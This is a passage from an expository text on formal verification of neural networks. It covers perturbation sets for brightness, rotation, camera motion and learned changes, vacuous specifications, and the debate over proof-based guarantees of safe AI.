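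Shrinking the radius doesn't solve this, because a ball small enough to exclude every picture of a 5 may also exclude many pictures of a 3, and the network can still fail on those. A better measure of distance would place every picture of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with that distance and one labelled example of each digit, we could classify any new picture by finding the nearest example.

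In photographs too, the size of a change doesn't determine whether the image still shows the same thing. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, alter a photograph of a rose hip with noise, motion blur or stronger colours, each a change of ℓ∞ size 240/255. The photograph still shows a rose hip after each of these changes, but a fourth change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. They propose measuring how far a change moves the image towards training images from other classes, relative to how far it can move in those directions before the class changes. With finitely many directions, a limit on this measure is a list of linear inequalities, which a solver could accept, but the directions are only estimates from the training data. Other researchers have trained networks to judge visual similarity,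 but those networks also have adversarial examples.

The mismatch also distorts tests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that three people and GPT-4 examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified. They judged 727, more than a quarter, invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or added signs of a different one.

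### Brightness, rotation and camera movement

A solver can work with perturbation sets other than balls. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that its verifier can handle any set made up of finitely many regions with flat sides, but leaves open how to define the set of images that look similar.

Brightness is the easiest case. If b is the change in brightness, the property is

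∀b (−β ≤ b ≤ β ⇒ N gives x₀ + b the class c),

where x₀ + b means adding b to every pixel. It has one quantified variable however many pixels there are, and it is linear. At (1, 1), the small network scores 2 + 2b for any b above −1, so it keeps its class until the picture is completely black. In the ℓ∞ ball, where the two pixels can move separately, it lost robustness at 1/2.

Rotation also has only one variable, the angle θ, but pixel values depend on it through sines, cosines and interpolation between neighbouring pixels. Verifiers therefore enclose each pixel's value between two straight lines in θ. To find the lower line, the method DeepG computes the rotated image at a sample of angles and fits a line just below each pixel's sampled values. It then works out how far the true curve could dip below the line between samples, and lowers the line by that much. For example, if every angle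 is within 0.05° of a sample and the gap between curve and line changes by at most 0.2 per degree, lowering the line by 0.01 is enough. DeepG finds the upper line in the same way.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction, this cut the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds, and both versions certified 98% of the images.

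These methods have to divide the range of angles into short intervals. With intervals of 6° instead of 1°, the MNIST figure fell to 86%. Short intervals help partly because straight lines fit a short piece of a curve better. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) gives a more fundamental reason. If a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. But averaging two differently rotated 3s can produce an image that looks like an 8. A good network should classify that image as an 8, so a single pass covering both rotations has to fail.

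Moving the camera changes an image in ways that rotating the picture does not. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive each pixel's value from the camera's position and orientation, then bound it with straight lines in a similar way. The formula requires a flat subject, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it, and a lens with known distortion. If the camera only turns on the spot, the subject need not be flat. Durand and colleagues point out that a norm ball large enough to contain all these views would also contain so many other images that a verifier could prove nothing.

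The two groups' results show how quickly certification becomes difficult. The networks differ, so the rows are not a ranking of methods:

| Change | Images | Certified | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation up to 10° either way | CIFAR-10 | 65% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Rotation up to 5° either way | TinyImageNet | 18% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | MNIST | 25% | Durand and colleagues |
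| Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | CIFAR-10 | 7% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | Traffic signs | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera moves by 10 cm | Runways | 16% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera turns by 1° | Runways | 1% | Durand and colleagues |

The runway network, which indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, was not trained for robustness. The network does not necessarily fail on an image that lacks a certificate, because the straight lines allow some images that no camera movement produces, and some of the traffic-sign queries timed out.

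Even here the user has to invent part of the input, because turning the camera brings pixels into view that the original photograph does not contain. When these were filled with black, the usual choice, 34% of CIFAR-10 images were certified for turns of up to 2.5°. Repeating or mirroring the edge of the picture raised this to 42%.

### Variation learned from data

For changes such as different lighting, nobody has a formula. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes learning one from pairs of pictures taken before and after the change. A generator network G takes the original picture x₀ and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed picture. The property becomes

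∀z (‖z‖₂ ≤ α ⇒ N gives G(x₀, z) the class c).

G is itself a neural network, so a verifier can treat G followed by N as one larger network. The statistical justification, according to *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), is that if training has gone well enough, then with high probability every real changed picture is within some small distance β of one that G can produce. A proof about G's pictures therefore covers the real ones only if N also keeps its class within β of each generated picture, which would require a second quantified variable for the remaining difference. The guarantee is also limited to the kind of change in the data, so if all the pairs show rain, the proof does not cover snow.

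In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) apply the idea to steering. They train a generator on images from a driving simulator, mark out the regions of z that correspond to manoeuvres such as left and right turns, and use α,β-CROWN to check whether the controller steers correctly throughout each region. They include brightness changes and motion blur by adding altered images to the training data. The formula now roughly expresses "on every left-hand bend, steer left", but "left-hand bend" means any image the generator produces from the left-turn region.

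A more recent method, from *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026), needs no images of the change. It applies to models that turn both pictures and text into vectors and label a picture with the closest text. The user describes a change in words, for instance from "a photo of a gyoza" to "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two texts define a plane, and the method rotates the part of the picture's vector that lies in that plane from one description towards the other. An exact formula then gives the points where the label changes. In the paper's example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa". The certificate's quantifier ranges over vectors rather than pictures. The paper reports that in experiments the vectors agree well with real images of the intended change, but the certificate doesn't guarantee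 this agreement.

### Aircraft and pedestrians

These difficulties mostly don't arise in collision avoidance, because the network's five inputs are physical measurements such as distance and speed. The software's engineers wrote properties in these terms, and each condition, such as "the intruder is directly ahead", translates into an interval for one of the inputs. The proof still relies on accurate sensors and correct rescaling, but an engineer can read the formula and judge whether it matches the intended property.

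Now consider a car's camera. We would like to prove

∀x (P(x) ⇒ N reports a pedestrian in x),

where P(x) means that x shows a pedestrian. Nobody has a formula for P. If we declare P as a free symbol, the solver can choose its meaning, and will return a picture of an empty road as a "counterexample" by declaring that it shows a pedestrian. If we use a second network for P, the proof establishes only that N reports a pedestrian whenever the second network does. A correct formula for P would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and we would have no need for N.

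Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual way around this. The inputs that matter are those the network will meet in operation, which make up a small part of the input space with no precise definition. People therefore replace them with small regions around each picture in a dataset, where a person has already decided what each picture shows. But a picture of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose, or against an unfamiliar background, is unlikely to be within ε of any picture in the dataset.

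### Vacuous properties

The opposite mistake is an empty input set, which makes any "for all" property true, as a negative radius did in earlier examples. Suppose a user wants to check bright images and writes 200 ≤ x₁, using the camera's scale, while another line of the query requires 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. No value satisfies both, so the solver returns *unsat* for every network and the property looks proved.

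Hardware engineers have long dealt with such mistakes. Beer and colleagues, quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), estimated that 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and said that these passes always point to a real problem. Commercial verification tools for hardware and protocols now commonly check for vacuity, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

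The basic test for a neural network query is to delete the negated postcondition and run the solver again. The solver should now return *sat*, with an example of an input that meets the precondition. If it still returns *unsat*, no input meets the precondition. Local robustness passes this test for any ε ≥ 0, because the ball around x₀ always contains x₀, but properties with handwritten preconditions may fail it.

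The same test works on other parts of the formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* defines a property as vacuous if some part of it has no effect on whether it holds. If a part occurs only once, we can test this by replacing it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, and checking whether the property still holds. For example, the formula for the small network requires both pixels to lie between 0 and 1. Around (1, 1), the proof for ε = 0.4 succeeds without this condition, so the condition is irrelevant there. For ε = 0.6, the property holds only because of the condition. An irrelevant condition isn't necessarily a mistake, but the reason for including it is worth checking.

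SMT solvers can often provide this information along with the answer. If the user names the assertions, the command `get-unsat-core` returns a subset of them that is contradictory. If that subset contains only conditions on the input, the proof did not use the network. A subset that includes assertions about the network doesn't show that the contradiction depends on them, because the solver may return unnecessary assertions.

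None of these tests detects a precondition that only unrealistic inputs satisfy, such as aircraft states that never occur in flight. We can find such preconditions by counting how many inputs recorded from the real system satisfy them. If none do, the proof may be correct but irrelevant to the system's behaviour.

### The dispute over guarantees for AI

Some researchers want to prove far more than robustness. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, such a proof would need a model of how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. The specification can be a limit on the probability of harm. Here the model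 of the world becomes part of the formula, so if the model is wrong, a correct proof may not apply to the real world.

Critics argue that such models are out of reach for the threats people worry about most. They say that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate data about its starting state, and mapping a millionth of one human brain has already produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The critics cite the Mars rover Perseverance as an example of what verification does achieve. Engineers proved that certain bugs could not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions.

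The critics add that a proof describes a design, so the owner of a supposedly safe machine still has to check that the machine matches that design, down to the circuits. People who use an AI system over the internet cannot inspect it at all.

Defenders reply that the proposals need a weaker claim than the one being criticised. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make listed pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a given area or after a given time. Proving that a synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list doesn't require simulating a body, because the software's inputs and the list's entries are all strings of letters.

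This reply seems partly right. Like the collision-avoidance system, a synthesiser with a fixed list has inputs with an exact meaning, and people can check the formula. But the list is a proxy for "harmful", much as the norm ball is a proxy for "looks the same", and a dangerous sequence missing from the list will pass. How much such proofs can contribute depends on how many serious risks have a narrow point like this, where a well-defined condition blocks most of the harm.

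The critics accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with models of the world. Since then, AI has helped solve many open mathematical problems and write proofs such as Murray's about rounding, so proofs are becoming a much smaller obstacle. AI may speed up modelling too, but somebody still has to test a model against the world, which takes experiments as well as reasoning. A better prover would not have helped the MNIST network certified at radius 0.4, because the proofs were already correct and the formula required the network to misread digits.
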